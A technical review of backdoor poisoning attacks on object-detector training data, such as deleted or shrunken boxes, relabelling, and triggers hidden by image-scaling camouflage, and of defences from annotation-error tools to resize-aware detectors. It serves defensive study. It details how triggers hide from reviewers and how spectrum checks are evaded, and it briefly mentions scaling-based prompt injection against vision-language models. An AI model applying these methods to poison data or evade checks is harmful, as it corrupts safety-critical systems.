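The deleted boxes do share a feature, the trigger. Experts who reviewed 600 COCO images for Penquitt and colleagues found that 13.1% of the visible objects had no box. If omissions were independent, the chance of five people in the same T-shirt all lacking boxes would be 0.131⁵, or about 1 in 26,000. An auditor who knew which shirt to look for would therefore need only a handful of photographs to spot the pattern. Without knowing the trigger, the auditor would have to test thousands of shirts, bags, stickers and patches, and some would match missing boxes by chance.

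### How tools look for annotation errors

Since nobody can re-annotate every dataset, developers use software that compares the annotations with the output of a trained detector. A typical tool of this kind is ObjectLab, which Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023), in *ObjectLab*, designed to work with any detector. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Split the dataset into five parts. For each part, train a detector on the other four and run it on the part left out, so that no detector is tested on images it has memorized.
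2. Look for missing boxes. If the detector reports an object with a confidence above 0.95 and there is no similar box of that class in the annotation, the annotator may have overlooked the object.
3. Look for misplaced boxes by comparing each annotated box with the nearest overlapping prediction of the same class. The less they overlap, the worse the score.
4. Look for wrong classes. An annotated box is suspicious if the detector puts a nearly identical box there but is confident that it contains something else.
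5. Combine the three scores for each image and send the worst images to a human reviewer.

*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) uses the training loss instead. This is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it grows as the detector's output gets further from the annotation. In a two-stage detector, each stage has one loss for what is in a region and another for where the box lies. The method adds all four losses for each candidate box and ranks the boxes from highest total to lowest. It also treats every annotated box as a candidate, so a box drawn around empty background gets a score even if the detector finds nothing there.

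Both methods do well on simulated mistakes. Tkachenko and colleagues inserted errors into computer-generated street scenes, and 88 or 89 of the 100 images that ObjectLab ranked worst contained an error, depending on the detector. They also checked the 100 worst-ranked images from the full COCO training set by hand and found errors in 71 with one detector and 57 with another. Schubert and colleagues reviewed the 200 highest-loss candidates in several real datasets. In COCO, 24.5% were errors, and this rose to 61% when they restricted the search to missing boxes.

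These figures cover only the top of each list, so they give little indication of how many errors the tools missed. Penquitt and colleagues could measure missed errors because they had new annotations for every image. They compared ObjectLab, loss inspection and MetaDetect, which trains a second model to judge whether each detection is correct. Their baseline ranked every detection without a matching annotation by the detector's own confidence. Each cell gives precision, then recall, in percent, at the threshold that best balances the two.

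| Method | COCO | KITTI | Cityscapes | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence | 37.9 / 51.1 | 56.6 / 62.3 | 28.1 / 43.8 | 37.1 / 54.3 |
| ObjectLab | 34.5 / 27.9 | 41.0 / 33.5 | 24.0 / 38.8 | 29.2 / 23.0 |
| MetaDetect | 29.5 / 32.8 | 51.2 / 15.9 | 24.1 / 33.5 | 43.0 / 31.1 |
| Loss inspection | 13.9 / 31.1 | 21.3 / 24.8 | 18.9 / 41.5 | 7.2 / 14.3 |

The baseline had the best balance on all four datasets. Loss inspection had to use a different detector from the other methods, which may explain part of its poor results. Even the baseline found only half of the errors in COCO, and most of the annotations it flagged were correct.

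*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of pedestrians in KITTI, suggests that much of the problem lies in the detectors. Of 330 missing or badly placed pedestrian boxes, one detector proposed 260 and another only 186, and no ranking method can recover objects that the detector never proposes.

For a rough idea of the work involved, take the COCO example with 50 deleted boxes. Counting objects of all sizes, the 5,000 images contain about 24,000 annotation errors. At the baseline's precision and recall, a reviewer would have to look at some 33,000 flagged boxes, nearly as many as the 36,781 in the original annotations. About 26 of them would be the attacker's, or fewer than one in a thousand. This assumes that the tool finds malicious omissions as easily as honest ones. The reviewer would also have to recognize those 26 as part of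 an attack, and not just add the missing boxes and move on. (Adding them would at least remove that part of the poison.)

### When the tool learns from the poisoned data

None of the attack papers or tool studies discussed here tested an error-finding tool on backdoor poison. Any claim about how well these tools detect poison is therefore an inference, but there is a strong reason to expect them to do worse on it than on honest errors.

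ObjectLab and loss inspection normally use a detector trained on the dataset under review. If that dataset is poisoned, the detector may learn the backdoor. Suppose 500 images show a person with the trigger and no box. When ObjectLab splits the data into five parts and trains each detector on four of them, each detector trains on about 400 of these images. If it learns the backdoor with an ASR of 90%, it will miss about 90 of the 100 triggered people in the remaining part. For those 90, its output matches the attacker's annotations, so the tool finds no discrepancy. The tool is therefore likely to flag fewer poisoned images as the ASR rises.

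The theory behind loss inspection has the same gap. Schubert and colleagues prove, for a simplified classifier, that wrong labels have higher losses than correct ones if the errors are random and evenly spread over the wrong classes. This holds as long as the share of errors stays somewhat below (*C* − 1)/*C*, where *C* is the number of classes. With 20 classes, half the labels could be wrong and the correct class would still have a probability of 0.5, while each wrong class would have about 0.03. A backdoor breaks the assumption of evenly spread errors because one particular wrong answer has a probability close to 1 among images with the trigger, so the detector learns it and its loss is low.

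Even random errors in the training data make these tools less effective. In one test on street scenes, loss inspection's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 56.6 to 36.0 when its detector also trained on data with simulated errors.

An auditor can avoid the problem by using a detector trained on other data. For most of their comparison, Penquitt and colleagues used Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions and can work without training on the dataset under review. Such a detector would not have learned to ignore a person with a particular patch, so a deleted box should be about as easy to find as an accidental omission. The COCO results suggest it would find roughly half of the deleted boxes. The rate may be somewhat higher for large, clearly visible people, since many accidentally omitted objects are small or partly hidden.

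### Boxes that are slightly too small

An attacker can also poison the data while leaving every object with a box and the right class. In *ShrinkBox*, Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) made the boxes around some cars too small. Camera-only driver-assistance systems can use the size of a car's box to estimate how far away the car is, so a smaller box makes the car seem further away and may delay a collision warning.

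ShrinkBox reports results for several sizes of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 trained on KITTI. The medium YOLOv9 had an mAP of 65.8 when trained on untampered data, and the reported ASR was 96% at a poisoning rate of 4%. That rate is a share of eligible cars, not images, so it amounts to about 590 boxes, or 1.7% of all annotated objects. Whenever the ASR reached 95%, the average error in estimated distance was at least 5 meters on triggered images, compared with 1.6 to 1.7 meters for clean detectors. Distance errors on images without the trigger stayed near normal.

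Shahzad and colleagues say the attack goes undetected in dataset inspections, but they didn't test it with human reviewers or error-finding tools. In one example they show, a car's box has lost 34% of its area and still looks reasonable at a glance. But in their experiments, each poisoned car also had a cartoon ball pasted on it, which anyone looking at the picture would notice.

The small box lies inside the correct one, so their IoU is the ratio of their areas, which is 0.66 in the example. The 2025 KITTI study counted a box as misplaced only if the IoU was below 0.5, so it would have accepted this one. The tampering is meant to make each car look about 5 meters further away. An object's height in an image is roughly inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at 10 meters gets a box two thirds as high, with an IoU of 0.44. For a car at 50 meters, the IoU is about 0.83. A check for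 misplaced boxes could therefore catch many of the nearest cars but would probably miss the distant ones.

The same geometry casts some doubt on the 96%. The ASR includes only detections whose IoU with the shrunken box is at least 0.6. If the attack fails on a car at 10 meters and the detector draws a full-size box, the IoU is only 0.44, so this failure is excluded instead of lowering the ASR.

Other checks might work better, although nobody seems to have tried them on this attack. One is to look for errors that all go in one direction, as these do, because honest annotators draw some boxes too large and some too small. Another is to compare box heights with the distances KITTI records for each object. Shahzad and colleagues estimated distance from box height alone with an average error of 1.69 meters, for cars 10 to 60 meters away that weren't cut off by the edge of the picture. A shift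 of 5 meters is about three times that error, so the comparison should pick out many of the altered cars. Most image datasets don't include distances, however.

### Labels changed, pictures untouched

A dishonest annotation contractor may be unable to add a patch to the images. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the labels can be enough to plant a backdoor, because a combination of ordinary objects can act as the trigger. The experiments used multi-label classifiers, which list the kinds of object in an image but draw no boxes. In one experiment, the trigger was a person, a car and a traffic light in the same picture, and the altered labels left out the traffic light.

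With 1.5% of COCO images poisoned, mAP fell from 90.0 to 89.5 for the classifier ML-Decoder and from 82.6 to 82.3 for the classifier ML-GCN. Counting only images that a clean classifier got right, ASR was 89.1% for ML-Decoder and 96.1% for ML-GCN. With 5% of images poisoned in two versions of VOC, mAP fell by 0.9 to 1.5 points and ASR was between 85% and 94%.

Chen and colleagues tried seven defences, none of which searches for annotation errors. *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification*, a 2024 conference paper, proposes a defence based on how the model's weights converge during training, but this defence is also for multi-label classifiers. Chen and colleagues expect their attack to carry over to object detection and leave a fuller evaluation to future work.

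If it does carry over, each missing traffic light label would look like an accidental omission, and there would be no strange patch in the images. But if the attacker removes the traffic light label from every image that also shows a person and a car, as the method appears to do, no image will have all three labels. A table of which classes occur together would show this gap immediately. This is only an inference, and an attacker who removed the label from only some of these images would leave a less obvious gap.

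### True annotations, altered images

Cheng and colleagues did the reverse. Their attack, which later papers call Align, changes only the images and leaves every box and class name as it was. To make objects disappear, the attacker places small patches of colored noise in the background of the training images. The detector learns to associate the patch with background and later misses objects that carry it. To create false objects, the attacker places the patch on every object of one rare class, hair dryers, and the detector learns to report a hair dryer wherever the patch appears.

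They tested four detectors on COCO. The disappearance attack used a poisoning rate of 10% for the two YOLO detectors and 100% for the other two. The attack that produced false hair dryers needed only 0.16%, or about 190 of the 118,000 training images.

| Detector | Clean mAP, untampered data | Disappearance: clean mAP / ASR | False object: clean mAP / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 44.3 | 43.6 / 93.5 | 43.4 / 99.1 |
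| YOLOv8 | 53.9 | 53.6 / 85.9 | 53.4 / 96.3 |
| DETR | 39.9 | 39.1 / 50.7 | 39.3 / 94.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.3 | 40.1 / 77.0 | 40.2 / 91.9 |

The disappearance attack may be less reliable than these figures suggest, since *BadDet+* measured ASRs of only 32% to 38% when the size of the patch varied with the object. Cheng and colleagues didn't run any annotation check on their data, but the result is easy to predict. There are no missing, misplaced or misnamed boxes, so even a perfect check would find nothing beyond the mistakes that were already in COCO. (Other attacks use images whose annotations are true only until the training software resizes them.)

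Looking at the images might help. When one image in ten has patches of noise scattered across it, a reviewer would see several within the first few dozen. The hair dryers are harder to find, because a random sample of 100 images would include any of the 190 poisoned ones only about 15% of the time. But a reviewer who checked the dataset class by class would soon notice that every hair dryer had the same patch on it.

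## TransCAB: images that change when they are resized

Align used correct annotations but left patches of noise that a reviewer could see by opening the right images. Image-scaling camouflage hides the trigger as well. Before training, software usually shrinks each image to a fixed size, such as 416 by 416 pixels, whereas reviewers normally look at the full-size file. An attacker can alter the file so that the two versions show different things.

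*TransCAB* (2022, revised 2023) applied this technique to object detectors. In its main example, the full-size image shows a person and a bicycle, both with correct boxes. The shrunken image also shows a second person, who wears a particular T-shirt and has no box.

### Pixels that the resizer ignores

Software that shrinks a row of nine pixels to two doesn't necessarily use all nine. In an example from *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020), the first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old ones, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six old pixels have no effect on the result.

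Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the row is

200, 200, **20**, **20**, 200, 200, **20**, 200, 200

Most of this row is bright, but the shrunken row is 20, 20, which is nearly black. Averaging all the pixels in each half of the row would instead produce 120 and 160, which is much closer to how the row looks to a person.

Whether a resizing method ignores pixels depends on how many it reads around each sampling point and how much it shrinks the image. If it reads a window *σ* pixels wide and shrinks the image by a factor of *β* in each direction, it uses at most (*σ*/*β*)² of the pixels. For example, bilinear resizing often has a window of 2. When it shrinks an image from 1,664 pixels across to 416, *β* is 4, so it uses at most a quarter of the pixels. If the window widens along with the shrink factor, every pixel can contribute. A dataset owner can therefore check,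 without examining any images, whether a training pipeline is exposed.

The ignored pixels are in different places for different training sizes. An image that changes at 416 pixels may look perfectly normal at 512.

### From a sheep and a wolf to a backdoor

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described the weakness for the simplest method, nearest-neighbor scaling, which copies one old pixel for each new one. When it shrinks a 4-by-4 image to 2 by 2, it ignores 12 of the 16 pixels.

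Two years later, *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed that the problem affected widely used software. Nearly all the default resizing methods in the machine-learning frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch were vulnerable, as were commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. In one test, Baidu's service classified a picture of a sheep as a grey wolf with a score of 0.94. These were attacks on trained classifiers, but Xiao and colleagues also named data poisoning as a possible use.

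Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, then examined how the technique could hide backdoor triggers in classifiers' training data. As of August 2020, nobody had reported a real-world case, according to researchers at TU Braunschweig (2020).

Researchers soon applied the technique to models that do more than classify. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Han, Yang and colleagues planted backdoors in models that find lane markings. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one lying on its side. In one version of the attack, the road images were correctly annotated, but resizing them revealed the cones and a road bending the other way. Han and colleagues report a success rate of about 96% for their attacks with less than 3% of the data poisoned, and they tested the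 backdoors on two real unmanned vehicles. Research on the weakness continues in papers such as Zhao, Ji and colleagues' *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), which concerns written instructions that vision-language models can read only after an image is shrunk.

### Twenty images out of 14,041

*TransCAB* assumes a fairly careful owner, who chooses the detector, controls the training and checks the images against their annotations. The owner's only mistake is to check the images before they are resized. The attacker has to know what size the images will be resized to and by what method, but many owners use the defaults in public code.

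The trigger was apparently the same bear T-shirt that Ma and colleagues used. Their poisoned photographs also showed the wearer without a box, but anyone who looked at them could see that the box was missing.

The training set combined the 2007 and 2012 versions of PASCAL VOC and had 14,041 images. In the main tests, 20 of these (0.14%) were poisoned. Clean mAP, measured on 2,510 ordinary test images, was almost the same as for a clean detector, so, as with BadDet, it would not reveal the backdoor. *TransCAB* measured the ASR by counting how often the detector missed the person in the shirt in 16 videos, 10,798 frames in all, filmed in six kinds of indoor and outdoor scene.

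The results depended heavily on which 20 images were poisoned. The researchers drew ten random sets of 20 and trained a YOLOv4 detector with each. They report results for two of the detectors, which missed the wearer in 59% and 94% of frames. Clean mAP was nearly normal for all ten, so it did not indicate how strong each backdoor was.

The researchers deliberately picked three sets, which had average ASRs of 90%, 94% and 91%, and they take this as evidence that the attack can be made reliable. However, the 94% average matches that of the better random set to two decimal places, so the two may be the same set. Even across the three corresponding detectors, the ASR in individual videos ranged from 52% to 100%.

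The researchers also tested whether the same poisoned images work on different detectors:

| Poisoned images | Training size | ASR, YOLOv4 | ASR, other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 416 × 416 | 91.6% | 86.4% (YOLOv3) |
| 20 | 512 × 512 | 95.2% | 36.1% (CenterNet) |
| about 28 | 512 × 512 | 99.0% | 83.6% (CenterNet) |
| about 70 | 512 × 512 | 98.2% | 98.3% (CenterNet) |

The backdoor transferred poorly to CenterNet with only 20 poisoned images. But the resizing step is what changes the picture, so CenterNet received the same altered images as YOLOv4 and seems just to need more of them. Choosing an unusual detector gives some protection against a very small number of poisoned images, but not much against 70, which is still only 0.5% of this dataset.

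In another experiment, the backdoor made detectors report the person wearing the shirt as a dining table. The full-size images showed a table with a correct box, but after resizing, the same box contained the person in the shirt. With 20 poisoned images, the attack success rate was about 93% for Faster R-CNN. For CenterNet, it stayed below 80% even at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

The Faster R-CNN result contrasts with that of Ma and colleagues, who mostly failed to make this detector miss the wearer using poisoned data alone. *TransCAB* points to how detectors choose training regions. Faster R-CNN learns from a fairly balanced mix of regions with and without objects, so a box with the wrong class label has a good chance of being included. This design seems to make Faster R-CNN more vulnerable to poisoning that mislabels objects, even though it seems to protect the detector from poisoning meant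 to make it miss them.

### What a spot check would find

Suppose a reviewer opens 500 of the 14,041 images at random. Each poisoned image has a 500/14,041 chance, or about 3.6%, of being among them. The chance of meeting at least one of the 20 is therefore

1 − (1 − 500/14,041)²⁰ ≈ 0.52

The reviewer would have to open about 1,950 images to raise this chance to 95%. But even reviewing all 14,041 images at full size might reveal nothing, because at that size the poisoned images have the right boxes and class names.

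A very attentive reviewer might notice some traces. *TransCAB* acknowledges that the hidden person is faintly visible up close in one of its examples, but it didn't test its images on reviewers. The closest evidence comes from *Adversarial Preprocessing*, in which 36 people looked at images that each concealed a completely different picture. For resizing methods that skip pixels, participants usually missed the hidden picture when the file was much larger than the training size. For the bilinear and bicubic methods in Pillow, a Python imaging library, they noticed it every time. These two methods use every pixel, so an attacker has to change far more of the image.

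The owner can inspect the images at training size by saving each one exactly as the training code produces it, drawing the boxes on top and reviewing the result. The extra person would then be visible, without a box.

If a person in the resized image has no box, that might look like one of the many honest omissions in object detection datasets. It is much more suspicious if the person is absent from the full-size file, because a careless annotator can't make someone appear only after resizing. Reviewers should therefore compare the two versions whenever they find a missing box.

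Software that looks for annotation errors also needs to process the image as the training code resizes it. Grounding DINO, for example, could detect the unboxed person only in that version. At another size, it might process the harmless picture and produce detections that match the annotations.

For some datasets, an even simpler check is to list the image dimensions. The camouflage needs files considerably larger than the training size, but VOC photographs are usually no more than 500 pixels on their longer side, so twenty files several times that size would stand out. This wouldn't help with a dataset of modern phone photographs, in which every file is large.

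### Why Decamouflage missed so many

Software can also search for the tampering itself. Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, combined three methods:

- Scaling: shrink the image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. An ordinary photograph loses only fine detail, but a camouflaged one turns into a different picture.
- Filtering: replace each pixel with the darkest one in its immediate neighborhood, which tends to bring out a hidden picture, and again compare the result with the original.
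- Steganalysis: break the image down into waves of different frequencies and count the bright spots in the resulting spectrum. Ordinary images normally have one, and tampering tends to add more.

The first two methods measure how much two images differ. The measures are the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure. The three methods then vote on each image.

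Kim and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 attack images, in which the whole picture changed into an unrelated one when resized. When they set the thresholds using examples of the attack, the vote was right 99.9% of the time, missing 0.2% of the attack images and flagging none of the ordinary ones.

*TransCAB*'s developers then ran the methods on 34 of their own attack images and 34 benign ones. They report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of images:

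| Method | Measure | Attack images flagged (of 34) | Benign images flagged (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | MSE, default threshold | 21 | 6 |
| Scaling | MSE, higher threshold | 19 | 0 |
| Scaling | SSIM | 8 | 6 |
| Filtering | MSE | 0 | 0 |
| Filtering | SSIM | 0 | 0 |
| Steganalysis | number of bright spots | 24 | 19 |

These results are poor mainly because most of each poisoned picture doesn't change. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, a sheep might become a wolf, and nearly every pixel would differ. In *TransCAB*, the street, the bicycle and the other people stay the same, and only the area with the hidden person changes.

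Averaging over the whole image dilutes this difference. Suppose the person fills 5% of the picture and the squared difference there averages 10,000, a pixel error of about 100 brightness levels. Elsewhere it averages about 220, the typical figure for ordinary images in the Decamouflage study. The MSE is then 0.05 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 220, or about 710, far below the default threshold of 1,715. The same change across the whole picture would give an MSE of 10,000.

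The false alarms have a different cause. The benign images were apparently retouched photographs, and *TransCAB* suggests that the retouching added bright spots to their spectra. The paper also reports that larger images tend to have more spots. Steganalysis flagged 19 of the 34 benign images, whereas Kim and colleagues found more than one spot in only 0.7% of ordinary images. The false positive rate for ordinary photographs may therefore be much lower than in this test.

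The researchers give no result for the vote, but the table puts bounds on it. Filtering flagged nothing, so a majority required both scaling and steganalysis to flag the same image. With MSE at its default threshold, the vote would have caught between 11 and 21 of the 34 attack images and wrongly flagged at most 6 benign images.

*TransCAB* calls the error rates unacceptable. This is reasonable if the aim is to remove every poisoned image, but an owner who only wants to know whether anyone has tampered with a dataset needs to find just a few. Scaling with the higher threshold caught 19 of 34 attack images with no false alarms. At that rate, it would find about 11 of the 20 poisoned images in the VOC experiment.

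However, 34 benign images are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even with no false alarms in 34 images, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%, which would mean more than 1,100 wrongly flagged images in a dataset of this size. The researchers also don't explain how they chose the higher threshold. If they chose it after seeing these results, it would probably do worse on new images.

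### Detectors that look in the right place

Later methods detect small changes much better. Quiring, Müller and Rieck compared 19 versions of old and new checks in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), using photographs from ImageNet, a large dataset for classifiers. They set each check to wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary images.

When resizing changed the whole picture, the best new check was right every time. When resizing only made a small square appear in a corner, all the older checks, including Decamouflage's, were right about 50% of the time. Guessing would have done equally well, because half of the test images were ordinary. Four new checks were right 76% to 90% of the time.

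The two most accurate checks look for regularly spaced tampering. A resizer samples pixels on a grid, so the tampered pixels also lie on a grid, which produces peaks in the image's frequency spectrum. The defender can calculate exactly where these peaks should be from the image's stored size and the training size. Decamouflage counts bright spots in the spectrum without using this information, so it can mistake natural patterns for tampering.

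The other two methods compare small areas instead of whole images. One uses neighboring pixels to repair the pixels that the resizer would read, then shrinks both the repaired and the unrepaired image. It divides the results into patches and looks for a patch that differs unusually strongly between the two, which avoids the dilution that defeated Decamouflage.

The check caught about 81% of the attack images. Its accuracy was higher, at 90%, because half of the test images were ordinary and it wrongly flagged only about 1% of those. The other three new checks caught between 53% and 63% of the attack images.

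If the best check did equally well on the poisoned VOC dataset, it would flag about 16 of the 20 poisoned images and 150 clean ones. A reviewer could compare the full-size and resized versions of all 166 in an afternoon. When the researchers instead required at least two of their three best checks to agree, they detected 70% of the attack images and flagged none of the ordinary ones. At that rate, the owner would find about 14 of the 20 poisoned images.

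This is encouraging, although Quiring, Müller and Rieck didn't test any images made for object detectors. Their square covered less than 0.5% of the resized picture. A person in a T-shirt would usually cover more, which should make the tampering easier to find. But a multicolored square was harder to find than a black one, and a person is also multicolored.

An attacker who knows about the spectrum checks can evade them. In tests with the small square, Quiring, Müller and Rieck altered the attack images to do this, and the checks became useless while the backdoors still worked. Checks that compare the pixels themselves should be harder to evade, because evading them makes the tampering more visible, so the researchers recommend using both kinds. They warn that an attacker might defeat the patch comparison by spreading a trigger over several patches, but they didn't test this.

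### Safer ways to resize

An owner can also prevent the change without finding the poisoned images. The most reliable way is to use a resizing method that takes every pixel into account. *Adversarial Preprocessing* includes a review of the source code of three imaging libraries, as they were in 2019 and 2020:

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | skips pixels | skips pixels | skips pixels |
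| Bilinear | skips pixels | skips pixels | uses all |
| Bicubic | skips pixels | skips pixels | uses all |
| Area | uses all | uses all | uses all |

The same method can thus be safe in one library and unsafe in another. Han and colleagues examined 21 open-source lane-detection models and found that 11 used Pillow's bilinear or bicubic method, while 9 used the OpenCV versions, which skip pixels when the shrink factor is large. (The remaining model mixed two methods.)

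Area scaling averages all the pixels that fall within each new one, as in the second calculation for the toy row. It is slower, can blur the image, and leaves faint traces of a hidden picture. In tests on classifiers, these traces were too weak to produce the attacker's result, but they sometimes caused a wrong answer. To avoid this, *Adversarial Preprocessing* proposes a median filter that replaces each pixel the resizer would read with the median of its neighbors, which removes the hidden picture before the image shrinks.

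Current versions of PyTorch, the framework in which many detectors are written, are safer than older ones for some resizing methods. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *Resize* now smooths images by default when it uses the bilinear or bicubic method. It always did this for images in Pillow's format, but smoothing only became the default for tensors, PyTorch's own number format, in version 0.17 of torchvision, its image library. Nearest-neighbor scaling still has no smoothing.

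The detection models in torchvision, such as Faster R-CNN, also resize images themselves. In version 0.21, whose source code Debian hosts, this step uses bilinear interpolation and leaves smoothing off, which is the default. An owner could therefore read the documentation for *Resize*, conclude that the pipeline was safe and still train on images that had lost most of their pixels.

How much this matters depends on the size of the photographs. Faster R-CNN in PyTorch typically resizes the shorter side to 800 pixels, which enlarges VOC photographs. Enlarging uses every pixel, so the camouflage has no effect. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels shrinks by a factor of 3.75, and resizing with a 2-by-2 window then uses at most 28% of its pixels. An owner with large photographs could shrink them with area scaling before the detector receives them.

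*TransCAB* suggests two other measures. One is to avoid default training sizes, since an image made for 416 pixels is unlikely to change the same way at 448. This takes almost no extra work, but it works only if the attacker can't guess the size.

The other defense is to resize each image twice, first to a random size and then to the training size. The random size must not be a whole-number multiple of the training size, or the hidden picture might survive. The researchers report that this worked in their experiments but give no figures. The random step has to come first. Their own training code varied the scale of images at random, as most detectors' code does, and the backdoors still worked, perhaps because the hidden person had appeared before that step.

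All these measures stop the hidden picture from reaching the detector, but they don't reveal that anyone tampered with the dataset, as Quiring and Rieck point out. An owner who only changes the resizing method might keep buying images from the attacker and miss other poison from the same source. Checking the original files for tampering first would avoid this.

Even with safer resizing, people and models may not receive the same information. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite problem in vision-language models, where a visible detail disappears when the image shrinks. They constructed pairs of images that require opposite answers to the same question but become identical, bit for bit, after resizing. They could do this for 17 of the 20 preprocessing configurations they examined, and even averaging methods equivalent to area scaling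 could erase the difference. Nobody seems to have used this to poison a detection dataset. But if an annotator draws a box around something that is visible only at full size, the detector trains on a box with nothing in it. Reviewers therefore have reason to check the resized images even when the resizing method uses every pixel.

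## AutoDetect: searching training images for foreign patches

A pasted patch is visible in the full-size image, unlike a trigger hidden by image scaling, so software can search for it without training a detector or reading the annotations. Liezenga and colleagues, the TNO researchers who studied military detectors, built a tool called AutoDetect that does this. They also tested patch poisoning on a small dataset, where it lowered clean accuracy enough to reveal the attack.

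### Poisoning a small dataset

The dataset, MilCivVeh, has 1,456 images from public online sources, with 2,438 annotated objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. Liezenga and colleagues used the BadDet attack that puts one patch in the corner of an image and relabels every car and tank in it as "military truck". They tried nine patch sizes at each poisoning rate and measured clean accuracy with the F1 score. The table gives the lowest and highest result across the nine sizes, in percent.

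| Detector | Poisoning rate | F1 on clean images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4 to 86.0 | 17.3 to 28.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0 to 75.1 | 35.0 to 52.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9 to 92.2 | 5.2 to 10.0 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9 to 86.1 | 17.3 to 39.4 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6 to 76.7 | 37.1 to 49.5 |

At a poisoning rate of 30%, YOLOv3 lost between 8 and 17 F1 points. Even without knowing that a clean detector scores 94.2, the owner would question an F1 of 80 on three classes of mostly large objects. A table of which classes the detector confuses would then show cars and tanks classified as trucks. The problem would also appear on a test set held back from the poisoned dataset, because the predictions of a detector that hasn't learned to follow the patch don't match the attacker's annotations either.

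The ASR figures probably overstate the backdoor's effect. Liezenga and colleagues found that the detectors often labeled objects "military truck" at about the same rate in clean images as in patched ones, and sometimes at a higher rate in clean images. If a detector mislabels 20% of tanks with the patch in view and 20% without it, the patch has no effect. In NIST's terms, such mislabeling is closer to availability poisoning than to a backdoor.

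Liezenga and colleagues attribute the damage to the large share of wrong labels. Wrong labels could do this in a small dataset, where many situations appear in only a few images. Suppose a detector hasn't learned to recognize the patch, and ten of its training images show tanks in snow. At a poisoning rate of 40%, there is a 17% chance that most of those ten are labeled "truck", in which case the detector may learn that a tank in snow is a truck. The chance is 5% at a poisoning rate of 30% and 0.6% at 20%. With 1,000 such images, it would be practically zero at all three rates.

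They also give the detector few examples to learn the patch from. Even if all 1,456 images had been in the training set, 30% would be only 437, compared with about 35,000 in COCO. Manoj and Blum's theory suggests that the number of examples matters more than the percentage. An attacker can add examples only by mislabeling more of the dataset, which lowers clean accuracy further.

Small numbers of poisoned images can still be harmful. Ma and colleagues planted their T-shirt backdoor with about 550 photographs and no visible loss of accuracy, although their trigger was large and sat on the object itself, and the photographs made up only a few percent of a bigger dataset. The MilCivVeh result is evidence about only one rather clumsy attack on one small dataset.

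### How AutoDetect scores an image

AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a much shorter description and then rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs should rebuild roads and trees fairly well and do worse on a strange pattern. The method has five steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on ordinary images. Liezenga and colleagues used the COCO training set, even for auditing other datasets, because training on images from the dataset under review gave no better results.
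2. Run it on a small set of images known to be clean, and record how far each rebuilt pixel is from the original.
3. Average these errors over small squares, called slices. In the main tests the images were 320 by 320 pixels and the slices 25 by 25.
4. Fit a normal distribution to the slice errors of the clean images.
5. Compute the slice errors of each image under audit, take the largest, and flag the image if that error lies in the upper tail of the distribution. Liezenga and colleagues suggest a threshold at the 95th percentile or higher.

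Suppose the clean slices have an average error of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The 95th percentile is then 10 + 1.645 × 4, or about 16.6. A photograph of a tank, cut into only four slices for simplicity, has errors of 6 for the sky, 9 for the road, 11 for the tank and 14 for some trees. Its largest error, 14, is below 16.6, so it passes. If a patch covers the road slice and raises its error to 30, five standard deviations above the average, AutoDetect flags the image.

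Using the worst slice avoids the dilution that made Decamouflage fail. A 25-by-25 patch covers only 0.6% of a 320-by-320 image. If the error were 30 inside the patch and 10 elsewhere, the patch would raise the average error over the whole image from 10 to only 10.12.

The threshold is harder to understand in a full-size example. An image of this size holds 144 non-overlapping slices, and AutoDetect checks all 87,616 possible positions. If 5% of clean slices exceed the threshold, a typical clean image should have several that do, and AutoDetect would flag nearly everything. But Liezenga and colleagues report 95% accuracy on VOC with this threshold, in a test where half of the images were clean. If AutoDetect had flagged all the clean images, its accuracy would have been at most 50%. Perhaps their software compares the worst slice of each image with the worst slices of clean images, which would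 solve the problem. Setting the threshold that way would probably be best for anyone rebuilding the tool.

### Detection results

The researchers tested AutoDetect on the test images of three datasets, plus a copy of each image with a colorful, slightly transparent 25-by-25 patch at a random position. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the uncertainty about the threshold doesn't affect it.

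| Dataset | AutoDetect | PAD | PaDiM | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.965 | 0.633 | 0.637 | 0.924 |
| MilCivVeh | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.538 | not tested |
| VOC | 0.970 | 0.725 | 0.555 | 0.939 |

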